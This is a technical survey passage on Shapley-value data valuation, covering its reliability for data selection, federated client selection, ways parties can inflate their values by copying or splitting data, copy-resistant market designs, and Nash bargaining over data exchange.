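The first results, from 2019, were encouraging. Ghorbani and Zou deliberately mislabelled 600 of 3,000 emails, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothing. When they inspected the examples in each dataset from the lowest Shapley value upwards, they found the mislabelled ones early in all three. Inspecting the examples by leave-one-out value was slower, and for two of the three models it worked about as well as inspecting them at random.

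Ghorbani and Zou also used UK Biobank records to predict breast and skin cancer, with 1,000 patients for each disease. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the records with the highest Shapley values and rose when they removed those with the lowest. To choose from a pool of 2,000 new patients without computing Shapley values for all of them, they trained a second model to predict a patient's value from the patient's features and diagnosis. Adding the patients with the highest predicted values improved the cancer model more than adding patients at random. The starting models were weak, however, with accuracies of 68.7% for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer on tasks where guessing would give 50%.

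In another test, they collected 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from an image search and valued each by how much it helped a model classify expert-labelled pictures. They dropped the pictures with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their values. Accuracy on new expert-labelled pictures rose from 29.6% to 37.8%, though the experiment does not separate the effects of dropping and reweighting pictures.

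Later results were less consistent. Kwon and Zou found cases in which choosing data by Shapley value did no better than choosing at random. Wang and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result, reviewed the conflicting reports and noted that success varied with the dataset, the performance measure and the number of examples chosen.

This failure can occur in the four-hospital example. If 90% of patients resemble those at hospitals A, B and C and 10% resemble those at D, the Shapley values are 0.3 each for A, B and C and 0.1 for D. Suppose a buyer with no data of its own can afford one, two or three of the datasets.

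| Datasets chosen | Highest Shapley values | Average random choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.975 | 1.00 |

After the first purchase, a buyer who follows the ranking pays for the same records again. Choosing two datasets at random does better on average because it gives the buyer an even chance of getting D's.

### Conditions that guarantee a good choice

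Wang and colleagues prove that the ranking works when a pool mixes clean data with bad data, such as mislabelled examples. Suppose k of the items are clean, and replacing a bad item i with a clean item j never reduces performance, whatever other data S are in the training set:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) \le v(S \cup \{j\})$$

The k items with the highest Shapley values are then the best possible choice of k items. The gap between two items' Shapley values is a weighted average of these comparisons, so no bad item ranks above a clean one. And in any set of k items, replacing the bad ones with clean ones, one at a time, never lowers performance.

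Suppose the diagnoses in C's records have been scrambled, so C's data adds nothing to any model. With the 90/10 mix of patients, A and B now have values of 0.45 each, D has 0.1 and C has zero. A buyer who takes the top three gets all the clean datasets and a model that scores 1.0. But a buyer who takes only the top two still gets A and B, and a model that scores 0.9. The guarantee applies only when the number of datasets chosen equals the number of clean ones, because the condition does not compare clean datasets with each other.

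A stronger condition guarantees the best choice at every size. It requires that each item i have a fixed weight wᵢ, and that performance depend only on the total weight:

$$v(S) = f\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Bigr)$$

Here f is any function that never decreases as the total increases. Adding an item with a larger weight to any set of other items therefore gives at least as much value as adding one with a smaller weight, so its Shapley value is at least as high.

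For example, suppose three hospitals hold 1, 2 and 4 records from the same population, and v is the information gain ½ ln(1 + m) from m records. Each hospital's weight is its number of records. The hospitals' Shapley values are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.55, and the best pair is the two with the highest values. Those two values add up to 0.86, which understates the pair's joint value of 0.97, but the Shapley values still rank the hospitals correctly.

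This condition allows diminishing returns but not the kind of overlap found among the four hospitals. With the original 60/40 mix, B alone does better than D alone, so B would need the larger weight. But A and D together do better than A and B together, so D would need the larger weight. No choice of weights satisfies both.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, studied utilities that are close to additive. Their result covers utility functions that have diminishing returns and never fall as data are added. The ratio of an item's leave-one-out value to its stand-alone performance is 1 if the item adds as much to the rest of the pool as it achieves alone, and 0 if the rest of the pool makes it redundant. The curvature c is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. According to the summary in *Is Data Shapley Not Better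 than Random in Data Selection?*, the items with the highest Shapley values achieve at least (1 − c)² of the best performance possible with the same number of items.

If every dataset adds at least 90% of its stand-alone worth when it joins all the others, the guarantee is 81%. A group of n organisations could check this condition by training 2n + 1 models: one for each party alone, one without each party, and one for the full pool. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the data overlap. It is only about 4% for the hospitals with 1, 2 and 4 records, even though the ranking is exactly right, and zero for the four hospitals.

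Chi and colleagues conclude that scores meant for selection should be calculated differently. They propose finding the best order in which to add the items and scoring each item by its position. With the 90/10 mix, one best order is A, D, B, C. These scores work well for a buyer, but they would be a poor basis for paying hospitals because identical hospitals get different scores. The number of steps needed to find the best order exactly also grows exponentially with the number of items.

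### Experiments with clean and mislabelled data

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of data quality on seven standard datasets, including wind measurements and credit-card fraud records. They took 200 training examples and 2,000 validation examples from each dataset and trained logistic regression, a simple classifier. They estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 trained models, enough for 200 complete orderings of the examples. For comparison, they drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and best accuracy.

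With the original labels, training on the examples with the highest Shapley values worked at best slightly better than training on an average random subset, and much worse than training on the best one. Wang and colleagues then flipped a share of the labels. The more they flipped, the better the Shapley selection did, and at high rates it came close to the best random subset or beat it. A small neural network gave similar results.

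These tests used the same validation examples to compute the Shapley values and to judge the selection. This favoured the Shapley values, which makes their weak results on clean data more convincing. The comparison with the best random subset was also roughly fair in computing time, since the random search took 50,000 trained models and the Shapley values took 40,000. Someone who needs one good subset of a known size from clean data would therefore do better to use the same computing time for random search. However, a single calculation of the Shapley values gives a ranking that can be used for any subset size.

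### Predicting whether the ranking will work

The ranking is right whenever performance is an increasing function of the examples' total weight, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking how close a real utility function comes to that form. Estimating Shapley values by sampling already produces thousands of subsets with their accuracies. The analyst fits a weight for each example and an increasing function f to most of these subsets, then measures how well the fit predicts the accuracies of the rest. The fitting error is the average squared error divided by the variance of v, so 0 means a perfect fit and 1 means the fit is no better than always predicting the average.

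To test this, they made 200 versions of each dataset, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels, and selected 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples by Shapley value. They scored each selection on a scale where 0 means as good as the best random subset and −1 means no better than the average one. Selections were consistently good when the fitting error was low but varied widely when it was high, with some still good. This fits the theory, in which the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

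The diagnostic can compare versions of one dataset, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fitting errors from different domains may not be comparable. The same error could therefore accompany good selections in one setting and bad ones in another. For the four hospitals with the 90/10 mix, giving A, B and C equal weights and D a smaller one yields a fitting error of 2.4%, yet choosing two or three hospitals by Shapley value does worse than chance. The error is low because most of the variance comes from the empty coalition and D alone, and the weights fit both well. They do not capture D's contribution to the other coalitions, which matters most to a buyer choosing a second dataset.

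They also looked for a property that would explain when the fit is good. They took a random subset, changed the membership of some examples at random, and measured how strongly the accuracies of the two subsets correlated. In their experiments, a higher correlation went with a lower fitting error. Their theorem linking the two is much weaker. If ρ measures how similar the two subsets are (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated), the theorem's upper limit on the fitting error is never below 1/(1 + ρ) of the variance, so it cannot guarantee an error of less than half the variance.

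### NASH: a separate value for each test case

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) proposes NASH, a method for making Shapley values useful on clean data too. NASH keeps a separate Shapley value for each test case instead of one for overall accuracy.

Overall accuracy averages over many kinds of test case, and different training examples help with different kinds. The paper calls these the roles of the data. In one experiment, two training examples both had a Shapley value of 0.0036, but their values for individual test cases had a correlation of only 0.18, so they mostly helped with different cases. Overall values don't show this difference. They also stay the same whatever the buyer has already chosen, so the buyer can end up with duplicates or with examples from a single class.

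Performance on a single test case is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. Measured this way, a training example tends to be consistently good, bad or irrelevant. NASH's theory assumes that an example that ever corrects a wrong prediction never makes a right one wrong, and vice versa. On the wind dataset, exceptions made up about 0.02% of the sampled contributions for a typical example and at most 0.16%. These low rates are reassuring, but most contributions in a pool of 200 examples change no prediction, so exceptions must make up a larger share of the contributions that do.

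Under this assumption, the sum of the chosen examples' Shapley values for a test case is on average higher when the model gets the case right than when it gets it wrong. One can therefore set a threshold and predict a right answer whenever the sum exceeds it. The paper gives an upper limit on how often this prediction fails:

$$\delta = \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8V + \tfrac{4}{3}\,\phi_{\max}\,\gamma}\right)$$

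Here γ is the gap between the two averages, V is the variance of the sum over random selections, and φ_max is the largest absolute Shapley value. In one worked example, a buyer selects 400 of 2,000 examples and the paper states a limit of 0.4%, but the formula gives about 50% for the same numbers, which is useless as a guarantee. If the Shapley values are only a quarter as spread out and the gap is the same, the limit is about 0.01%. The paper's experiments therefore support the method more than this bound does.

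The remaining step is to combine the test cases. Simply averaging their Shapley values would bring back the overall values, because of additivity. Each test case has its own threshold, and once the chosen data have passed it, further help with that case is wasted. Finding every threshold would take too much computation, so NASH uses a curve with diminishing returns. For a set M of chosen examples, it maximises

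$$\sum_{x} -\exp\Bigl(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(x)\Bigr)$$

where x runs over the test cases, φᵢ(x) is example i's Shapley value for case x, and λ sets how quickly the returns diminish. The procedure is greedy: at each step it adds the example that increases this total the most.

For the four hospitals, A, B and C each have a value of 1/3 for a patient who resembles theirs, and D has a value of 1 for a patient who resembles its own. With the 90/10 mix and λ = 10, choosing A first increases the objective by 0.87, averaged over patients, while choosing D first would increase it by 0.10. Once the buyer has A, B would add only 0.03 and D would still add 0.10, so the buyer takes D next and gets a model that scores 1.0. With λ = 3, B would add 0.21 in the second step and D just under 0.10, so the buyer would choose B, the same mistake as with ordinary Shapley values. In this example, the buyer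 chooses D second only if λ is above about 6.2.

The experiments on logistic regression used datasets of wind measurements, telecommunications signals and speech sounds, again with 200 training and 2,000 validation examples each. Other experiments used two older language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on film reviews (8,530 examples to choose from), pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases (3,668) and pairs in which one sentence may imply the other (2,490). In the main tests, NASH gave higher accuracy than random selection and ordinary Shapley values at every selection size, and in the language tests it also beat three methods that estimate an example's influence from a single trained model. In additional tests it was more accurate in most cases. It remained more accurate when some labels were wrong, and it also improved selection by Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. The paper presents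 the gains as accuracy curves without an average figure, so it is hard to say how much a typical user would benefit.

Several checks suggest that the method's advantage does not depend on one particular setting. It outperformed ordinary Shapley values over a wide range of λ. Three curves with diminishing returns all did better than simple addition, and the exponential one did best. The method also adds little computing time. Once the Shapley values were known, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples, with 5,000 test cases, took about 53 seconds. Calculating those values takes no more computation than calculating the ordinary ones, because measuring a model's accuracy already requires checking each test case.

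The impossibility theorem applies to a buyer who sees one number per dataset. NASH does not contradict it because, with 2,000 test cases, NASH uses 2,000 numbers per dataset. A recipient could also use NASH to choose data for itself by starting with its own records in the set and using its own patients as the test cases. Hospital A would then choose D's records at once if λ were high enough.

### Whole datasets and federated clients

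The theorems also apply when the items are organisations' whole datasets rather than single examples, but the conditions are then harder to meet. A mislabelled example is simply bad, whereas a hospital with some wrong diagnoses may still be the only one with records of a certain disease. If 5% of D's diagnoses were wrong and all of B's were right, D's records would still help A more than B's would. Replacing D's dataset with B's cleaner one would then reduce performance, so the guarantee for clean and bad data would not apply. The condition with fixed weights is more plausible for parties that sample the same population and differ mainly in how much data they have, such as branches of one hospital group.

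The formula for large pools in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* also suggests when a ranking of organisations should work. It gives high values to large datasets that differ usefully from the population's data. When a few small datasets join a large, representative pool, their effects are small and nearly additive, so the parties with the highest values should be the right ones to add. Building a new training set from only those parties is riskier. If the population has too few elderly patients, the parties with many of them will have the highest values, and the new set may contain hardly any young patients.

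Most experiments on whole datasets come from federated learning, in which parties keep their data and train copies of a shared model. In each round, a server picks some of the parties (called clients), collects their updated models and averages them. The server can use Shapley values to decide which clients to pick.

Several studies found that choosing clients by their Shapley values improves accuracy. A survey, *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), describes a test on handwritten digits in which the Shapley-based method S-FedAvg reached 80% accuracy, compared with 40% for FedAvg, the standard method. In *Greedy Shapley Client Selection for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023), a server that favoured clients with high Shapley values reached higher accuracy, and did so sooner, than servers using any of five other methods, including S-FedAvg.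 Its lead was largest when the clients differed most. In some of these tests, each client added a different amount of noise to its updates to protect its privacy, which resembles the mix of clean and bad data for which the theory predicts success.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, studied the opposite case, a client that is valuable because it is different. They call a client a Maverick if it holds most or all of the data for some class, as a clinic for a rare disease might. When the clients included a Maverick, picking clients by Shapley value had no clear advantage over picking them at random, and training was slow either way. They argue that Mavericks get low scores early in training and average scores later, even when they hold more data than anyone else. They also designed a method that compares each client's mix of classes with the overall mix and picks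 Mavericks when their data would help the model most. With standard averaging, this method reached its target at least 26.9% faster than existing methods.

Part of the argument depends on a debatable definition of fairness, under which a client's share of the credit should match its share of the data. By that definition, a hospital with many duplicate records would deserve a high score. The slow training is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this definition.

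This result differs from the four-hospital example, where D has unique records and the highest Shapley value under the 60/40 mix, because the parties combine their data differently. When hospitals pool records, D's data fill a gap without harming anything else. When a server averages models, a model trained only on D's patients pulls the average towards D's classes and can make it worse on the other hospitals' classes, especially early in training. Shapley values computed on pooled data may therefore be a poor guide to choosing clients for federated learning.

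A bad choice is also easier to make up for in client selection than in buying datasets, because the server picks clients again in every round. A hospital that has bought the wrong dataset may have no money left for another.

There is little evidence yet from language models. Tamine and colleagues used their shortcut, which trains one model per source, to value nine sources of preference data. They checked the shortcut on four families of models by comparing its predictions with models actually trained on several sources in sequence. The discrepancies were at most twice as large as those between repeated runs of the same training. They then scored the models' answers with three reward models, which are programs that rate answers. The sources' Shapley values were broadly similar under all three, and several were close to zero. This suggests that the ranking does not depend heavily on which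 reward model does the scoring. But the main experiments do not test whether a model trained on the highest-ranked sources would beat one trained on randomly chosen sources.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve sources of text for instruction following, mathematics and computer code. The Shapley ranking had an average correlation of −0.04 with the ranking by leave-one-out value, the paper's measure of each source's gain. The correlation was −0.26 for code, −0.32 for instructions and 0.45 for mathematics.

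This is weak evidence against Shapley values. Each source had only three training examples, and the model was a logistic regression on word counts, not a language model. With twelve sources, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.3 in either direction. Leave-one-out values are also a doubtful benchmark, because they assign no value to duplicated data.

A small group of organisations may not need a ranking, because it can test combinations of datasets directly. There are only 120 ways to choose three datasets out of ten. NASH and similar shortcuts become useful when there are dozens of candidate datasets, or when each model takes a lot of compute to train.

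## How parties can raise their own Shapley values

Experiments on data selection treat each party's dataset as fixed. But once Shapley values decide what a party earns, the party has a reason to change the data it submits. Some changes raise its Shapley value without improving the joint model.

### Copying a dataset

Suppose hospital A enters its records twice, once under its own name and once under an invented one. The collaboration now seems to have five parties, four of them with identical records, so each of the four gets a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15. A collects 0.3 instead of 0.2, B and C drop to 0.15 each, and D keeps its 0.4. The joint model is as accurate as before. If an outside buyer pays $1 million, A earns an extra $100,000 from the second name, half from B and half from C.

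With ten names, A would receive 0.5. B and C can respond by using extra names too. If all three hospitals use two names, each hospital receives 0.2 again, but the analyst has to train 127 models instead of 15.

Copying raises A's total because the more copies A enters, the earlier the first one tends to join the pool. Only that first copy adds anything, and when data have diminishing returns, it adds more by arriving earlier. With enough copies, A's total approaches its stand-alone performance of 0.6. D gains nothing by copying, since its records add 0.4 whenever they arrive. With complementary data, copying lowers the owner's total. In the earlier example of tissue images and genetic data, each dataset has a value of 0.2. A second copy of the images would cut their owner's total to 0.13, because the first copy would be more likely to arrive before the genetic data, when images add nothing.

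*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* lists the Shapley value among the payment rules that a party can exploit by copying its data. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) tested this on handwritten digits in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*. An honest party held zeros and eights, and a copier held twos and eights, which it submitted under up to five names. As the copier added names, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. If a model recognised exactly the digits it had seen in training, using five names would raise the copier's share from 50% to 61%. In another test, adding up to 50 extra copies of one party's images slightly reduced the model's overall accuracy, so copying can also hurt whoever uses the model.

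A party can also copy records within its own dataset, and whether this raises its Shapley value depends on the utility function. Copying makes little difference to the accuracy of many models, but the information-gain formula counts every copy as a new measurement. Under that formula, if A, B and C each hold one record and A submits its record twice, A's value rises from 0.23 to 0.38.

Extra names are less useful when the reward is a model. At ρ = 0.7, the model-reward formula gives A a model worth 0.62 if A uses one name. If A uses two names, each receives a model worth only 0.50, and the second copy adds nothing to the first.

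### Splitting a dataset among several identities

An analyst who searches for duplicates might catch A submitting the same records twice, so A could instead put half its records under each name. In the four-hospital example, either half is enough to diagnose every patient who resembles A's, so A still collects 0.3.

Splitting can raise a party's total Shapley value even when every record adds something new. The three hospitals with 1, 2 and 4 records from the same population have Shapley values of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.55 under information gain. If the largest registers as two hospitals with 2 records each, its total rises to 0.59, and the values of the other two fall.

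*Mechanism for Collaborative Federated Learning* (Qi and Zhu, 2024) analyzes what happens when every party can split its records among several identities. It uses a version of the Shapley value that lets each party choose how many records to contribute, and assumes that performance depends only on the total number of records, with diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, splitting always raises a party's total Shapley value, so in equilibrium every party registers a separate identity for each of its records.

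In federated learning, splitting data among several identities also makes training less efficient. Each identity trains its own copy of the model on very little data, so the copies differ more and the server has to average them more often. In Qi and Zhu's analysis, the number of averaging rounds grows as the 3/4 power of the number of identities. If six hospitals with 23,247 images between them gave each image its own identity, training would take about 490 times as many rounds, assuming the constants in Qi and Zhu's two formulas are equal.

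They also simulated partial splitting with six real sets of skin-lesion images, each from a different hospital or data centre. They kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated each run 20 times.

| Identities | Averaging rounds | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (no splitting) | 6 | 72.6% |
| 12 | 6 | 62.8% |
| 12 | 12 | 63.4% |
| 12 | 48 | 59.3% |
| 60 | 6 | 54.3% |
| 60 | 48 | 55.8% |

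Splitting each dataset in two lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, and more frequent averaging did not restore it. Qi and Zhu imposed the splits themselves, so their simulation does not show how likely hospitals are to split their data.

Qi and Zhu compare Shapley payments with payment by last marginal contribution, which is the leave-one-out value. Under diminishing returns, a party that splits its data between identities loses money under this rule, because each part adds less when the other is already in the pool. Parties therefore keep one identity each, and training needs fewer rounds. However, the rule leaves part of the total unpaid, which would be 0.6 among the four hospitals.

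The rule also creates the opposite incentive, for parties with overlapping data to merge or pretend to have merged. If A, B and C registered as a single party, removing it would lower the pool's value by 0.6, so together they would receive 0.6 instead of nothing.

### Paying for records instead of groups

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call splitting a shell company attack, since a firm could spread its data over subsidiaries. They study the ordinary Shapley value with each group's dataset as one player. For this value, diminishing returns alone do not make splitting profitable. If U(s) is the expected performance with s records, Lee and colleagues' condition is

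$$U(s+3) - 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) - U(s) > 0$$

With diminishing returns, this means that the benefit of an extra record falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it does when a learning curve levels off. Suppose instead that performance with s records were 10s − s², so that the benefit fell by the same amount with each record. A party with two records and a party with one would together reach a performance of 21, and the first party would get 14 of this whether or not it split into two parties with one record each.

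To stop the attack, Lee and colleagues add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the rest of the data are divided into groups. They prove that only one rule satisfies this axiom and their versions of the four usual ones. It computes a Shapley value for every record and gives each group the sum of its records' values. Splitting a group's data under several names then doesn't change their total value, because each record's value stays the same.

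For the hospitals with 1, 2 and 4 records, the faithful rule assigns about 0.15 to each record, so the largest hospital gets 0.59 without splitting. That is the same amount it would get under the ordinary rule if all three hospitals had split completely. The faithful rule removes the reason to split because it already gives each hospital the value it would have after a complete split. The smallest hospital gets 0.15 instead of 0.18.

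The faithful rule does not stop a party from gaining by copying its records. Suppose A, B and C have 100 records each. A value of 0.6 is split equally among the 300 records, so A gets 0.2 however many names it uses. If A submits each record twice, it has 200 of the 400 records and gets 0.3, the same as it got by copying under the ordinary rule.

The faithful rule also takes more computation. With an approximation by Lee and colleagues, the number of evaluations grows only slightly faster than the number of records. Hospitals with thousands of records would still need thousands of evaluations, compared with 15 for four whole datasets. Many of the coalitions are also too small to train a useful model.

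### Cheating only while the data are being valued

In federated learning, the parties keep their data, so the server must ask them to retrain for every coalition it scores. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a party can raise its Shapley value by cheating only in these retraining runs. The joint model is already finished by then, so its quality doesn't suffer and the server has little reason to suspect anything.

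In this setting, the server divides each party's data into blocks, values each block and adds up the results. It therefore needs models that use only some of a party's blocks. Suppose D has two blocks, each covering half of its patients, or 20% of the test set. Each block has a leave-one-out value of 0.2. To measure the first, the server requests a model trained without it. If D secretly leaves out the second block as well, accuracy falls to 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the first block seems to be worth 0.4. D can do the same when the server measures the second block. This doubles D's total from 0.4 to 0.8.

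To raise its total Shapley value, a party has to know which coalitions' scores to raise and which to lower, because the total is a weighted sum of the scores of all coalitions. A coalition's weight is positive if the party supplies a larger share of that coalition's blocks than of all blocks, and negative if it supplies a smaller share. The party raises the score when the weight is positive by training on its whole dataset instead of the requested blocks, and lowers it when the weight is negative by corrupting its data. Hiding the coalition's other members from the party doesn't prevent this, because the party can estimate the likely sign of the weight from the blocks the server requests.

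Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three parties on seven tasks, including bank marketing, apartment rents, images and news articles. On average, it raised the attacker's Shapley value by 77% and its leave-one-out value by 97%. These are symmetric percentage changes, which normally divide the change by the average of the old and new values, so a positive value that rises by 77% has more than doubled. The other parties' combined Shapley value fell by 90% on average, while their leave-one-out values did not change. The attack also raised the attacker's Banzhaf value by an average of 51% and its Beta Shapley value by an average of 85%.

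Their alternative, Truth-Shapley, computes each party's total from coalitions of whole datasets only, then uses the Shapley formula again to divide that total among the party's blocks. The second step still needs models trained on some of the party's blocks, but their scores affect only how the total is divided. A party's total rises with the performance of every coalition of whole datasets that includes it, so the party does best by helping each one perform as well as possible. The guarantee assumes that each party wants a higher reward and believes its full dataset is the best it could submit. It doesn't cover a party that also wants to make the joint model worse.

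The attack left the parties' Truth-Shapley totals unchanged in every test, as the definitions guarantee. The attacker gains by training on its whole dataset when the server requests only part of it, but the coalitions that determine its Truth-Shapley total already include the whole dataset. The results without cheating are more informative, and they show that Truth-Shapley selected useful data about as well as the ordinary Shapley value. Models trained on the top-ranked blocks had an average performance score of 63.8 under Truth-Shapley and 63.7 under Shapley.

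When a hospital counts as a single player, as in the four-hospital example, its Truth-Shapley value is its Shapley value. Hospital A can therefore still raise its total to 0.3 by using a second name. The faithful rule prevents splitting by valuing each record, but a party's total then depends on models trained on parts of its data. In federated learning, this dependence makes overvaluation possible. A trusted central party that holds all the data can train those models itself, so the faithful rule suits pooled data better than federated learning.

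Other attacks alter the training data. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* describes how one participant can add small batches of synthetic data that increase its measured contribution while leaving the joint model about as good as before. Many scoring methods tend to rate unusual records as influential, and Wang et al. exploit this in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*. They submitted deliberately unusual examples, which increased an attacker's compensation by 185% to 643%, and they needed to see only the model's predictions.

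### Evidence from real platforms

The use of multiple accounts is the only one of these problems with evidence from deployed systems. Qi and Zhu cite a Business Insider report that platforms for AI training work and data found individuals controlling several accounts. They also note that Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, allows only one account per participant. These cases show that people use extra accounts when they can, but not that a Shapley rule led them to do so, because neither case involved Shapley payments.

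The evidence that parties can raise their Shapley values through copying, shell companies or data overvaluation comes from proofs and simulations, and some of the simulations use real medical images. Fake identities are probably less of a danger among hospitals that know each other than in an anonymous online market. A contract can treat all organisations under common ownership as one party, but it is much harder to check what a hospital does with its own data during a retraining run.

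### Why copy resistance conflicts with equal shares

Suppose only A and B pool their identical records, which together are worth 0.6. A rule that divides the whole total (efficiency) and treats identical datasets equally (symmetry) gives each hospital 0.3. If A submits its records again under a second name, each of the three identical datasets gets 0.2, so A receives 0.4. This argument uses only efficiency and symmetry, so replacing the Shapley value with another rule that satisfies both would not prevent A's gain. Qi and Zhu prove a similar result for splitting, that no rule satisfying all four Shapley axioms can resist it.

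Lee and colleagues' rule is consistent with this result, even though it satisfies versions of the four axioms and resists splitting, because its symmetry axiom compares groups record by record. If A divides its records between two names, each half contributes as much to every coalition as B's full dataset but gets only half as much credit. The faithful value therefore violates symmetry when applied to organisations.

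A rule that stops parties from gaining by copying data has to leave some of the total value unallocated, treat identical datasets differently (for example, by crediting whoever had the data first), or make additional identities hard to create.

Leaving some money unpaid discourages copying only if the parties don't later divide that money among themselves. Under the Banzhaf value, A gets 0.15 with either one name or two, but copying halves B's and C's values, which reduces the sum of all the values from 0.85 to 0.70. If the parties use Banzhaf values to divide a fixed payment, copying therefore raises A's share from 18% to 21%.

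### Copy-resistant markets and their price

Ohrimenko and colleagues describe a market designed by Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) that reduces a party's Shapley value according to how similar its data are to other parties' data. Suppose such a rule halves a party's value once for each other dataset identical to its own. A, B and C would each get 0.05, and using a second name would reduce A's total to about 0.04. Ohrimenko and colleagues object that the discount also penalises honest parties. A, B and C would lose three quarters of their value even if none of them had copied, and 0.45 of the total would not be allocated.

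The discount also lets a hostile party hurt the others at little loss to itself. If A took a second name, it would lose about 0.01, while B and C would lose 0.03 each. Sharing out the unpaid money in proportion to the discounted values would not always solve the problem. If D left, the three remaining discounts would be equal and cancel out, so copying would be as profitable as before.

Ohrimenko and colleagues make each identity pay to take part. A party may contribute data only if it also submits a task of its own, and it pays for the improvement it receives on that task. The market then divides the money according to the Shapley values of an adjusted utility function, which adds the members' own gains to the performance of the joint model:

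$$v'(S) = v(S) + \sum_{j \in S} \bigl[v(S) - v(\{j\})\bigr]$$

In the four-hospital example, A, B and C each pay 0.4 and D pays 0.6. D receives 52% of the 1.8 total and the others receive 16% each, so D gains 0.33 net and A, B and C each lose 0.11. If A used a second name, it would have to pay another 0.4 for a model it already has, and its net payment would rise from 0.11 to 0.28. A second name has a similar effect in the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, where everyone gets the full model and pays according to contribution. A's payment would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

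The proof that copying is never profitable in this market assumes that data are complementary, meaning that a dataset adds more to a larger pool. This is the opposite of diminishing returns. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the fees also deter A from copying in the four-hospital example, where the data overlap.

The choice of task is a more serious weakness. The fee depends on how much room the task leaves for improvement, and the argument about copies holds only if a copy has the same task as the original. If A's second identity submitted a test set made up only of patients like A's, its own records would already score 100%, so the fee would be zero. Under the market's formula for several tasks, A would then receive 0.10 overall instead of paying 0.11. The market would have to check that each task is genuine. It also excludes organisations that have useful data but no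 prediction task of their own.

| Rule | A under one name | A under two names |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, halved for each identical dataset | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Full models with payments | pays 0.20 | pays 0.50 |
| Participation fees, same task | pays 0.11 | pays 0.28 |
| Participation fees, easier task for the second name | pays 0.11 | receives 0.10 |

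### Rewarding truthful reports

Fees for extra identities do not stop a party from submitting false or noisy data under its own name. Scoring each party by how well its data help predict everyone else's can encourage honesty, since false data usually predict worse. With two parties, however, both can get the same score even if one has far more data, because each dataset provides the same amount of information about the other.

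In *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) combine a scoring method that encourages truthfulness with semivalues such as the Shapley value, so that rewards also reflect contributions. They present it as the first mechanism that provably achieves both aims. The guarantee covers only Bayesian models, which represent their uncertainty about the parameters as a probability distribution. It also holds only at equilibrium, so a hospital that expects others to submit false data has no guarantee that honesty is its best choice.

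Parties may also misstate what their data cost to collect and share. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* shows that payments based on Shapley or leave-one-out values give owners no reason to report these costs truthfully, so a buyer can end up with the wrong suppliers. The paper proposes auction-style payments instead, which separate a dataset's price from how much it contributed.

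## Bargaining over data exchange

Shapley payments and auctions both need someone to run a central calculation and announce the terms. Parties can instead negotiate directly. Each one compares what it expects to gain from the data it would receive with what it would lose by giving away its own, and an exchange goes ahead only if everyone involved agrees.

To judge a swap with D, A therefore only needs to know its own gain from D's records, not their Shapley value. For ten parties, testing every dataset alone and in pairs requires training 55 models, compared with 1,023 for exact Shapley values, though parties that want larger bundles would need more. The parties also don't have to agree on a test set, because each can judge offers on its own cases.

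### Nash bargaining and alternating offers

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard solution for two parties in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party would have if the talks failed. If an agreement gives the parties u₁ and u₂, and disagreement leaves them with d₁ and d₂, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

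among those that leave neither party worse off. Gains of 0.4 each give a product of 0.16, while gains of 0.7 and 0.1 give only 0.07, so for a given total the solution favours equal gains.

Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan (2024), in *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System*, list four properties, and only this solution has all four. It is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other agreement would help one party without hurting the other. It treats parties in identical positions equally. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen leaves the agreement unchanged, and so does changing the units in which either party measures its utility. Hospital A can therefore measure its utility by accuracy and D by money, without the common scale that Shapley values require.

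Suppose a hospital that gives another a copy of its records incurs legal and preparation costs equivalent to 0.1 in accuracy. If A and D swap records, A's model improves by 0.4 and D's by 0.6, so after costs A gains 0.3 and D gains 0.5. If they can also pay each other in units of accuracy, the Nash solution splits the total gain of 0.8 equally, so D pays A 0.1.

Under the Shapley-based payments of Nguyen and colleagues, D received money and A paid, because B and C hold the same records as A. In bargaining, B and C matter only if they change the disagreement point. If D could swap with B, it would still have 0.9 after costs if its talks with A failed. An agreement between A and D would then add only 0.3 to what they would otherwise have, and to split that equally, A would have to pay D 0.15.

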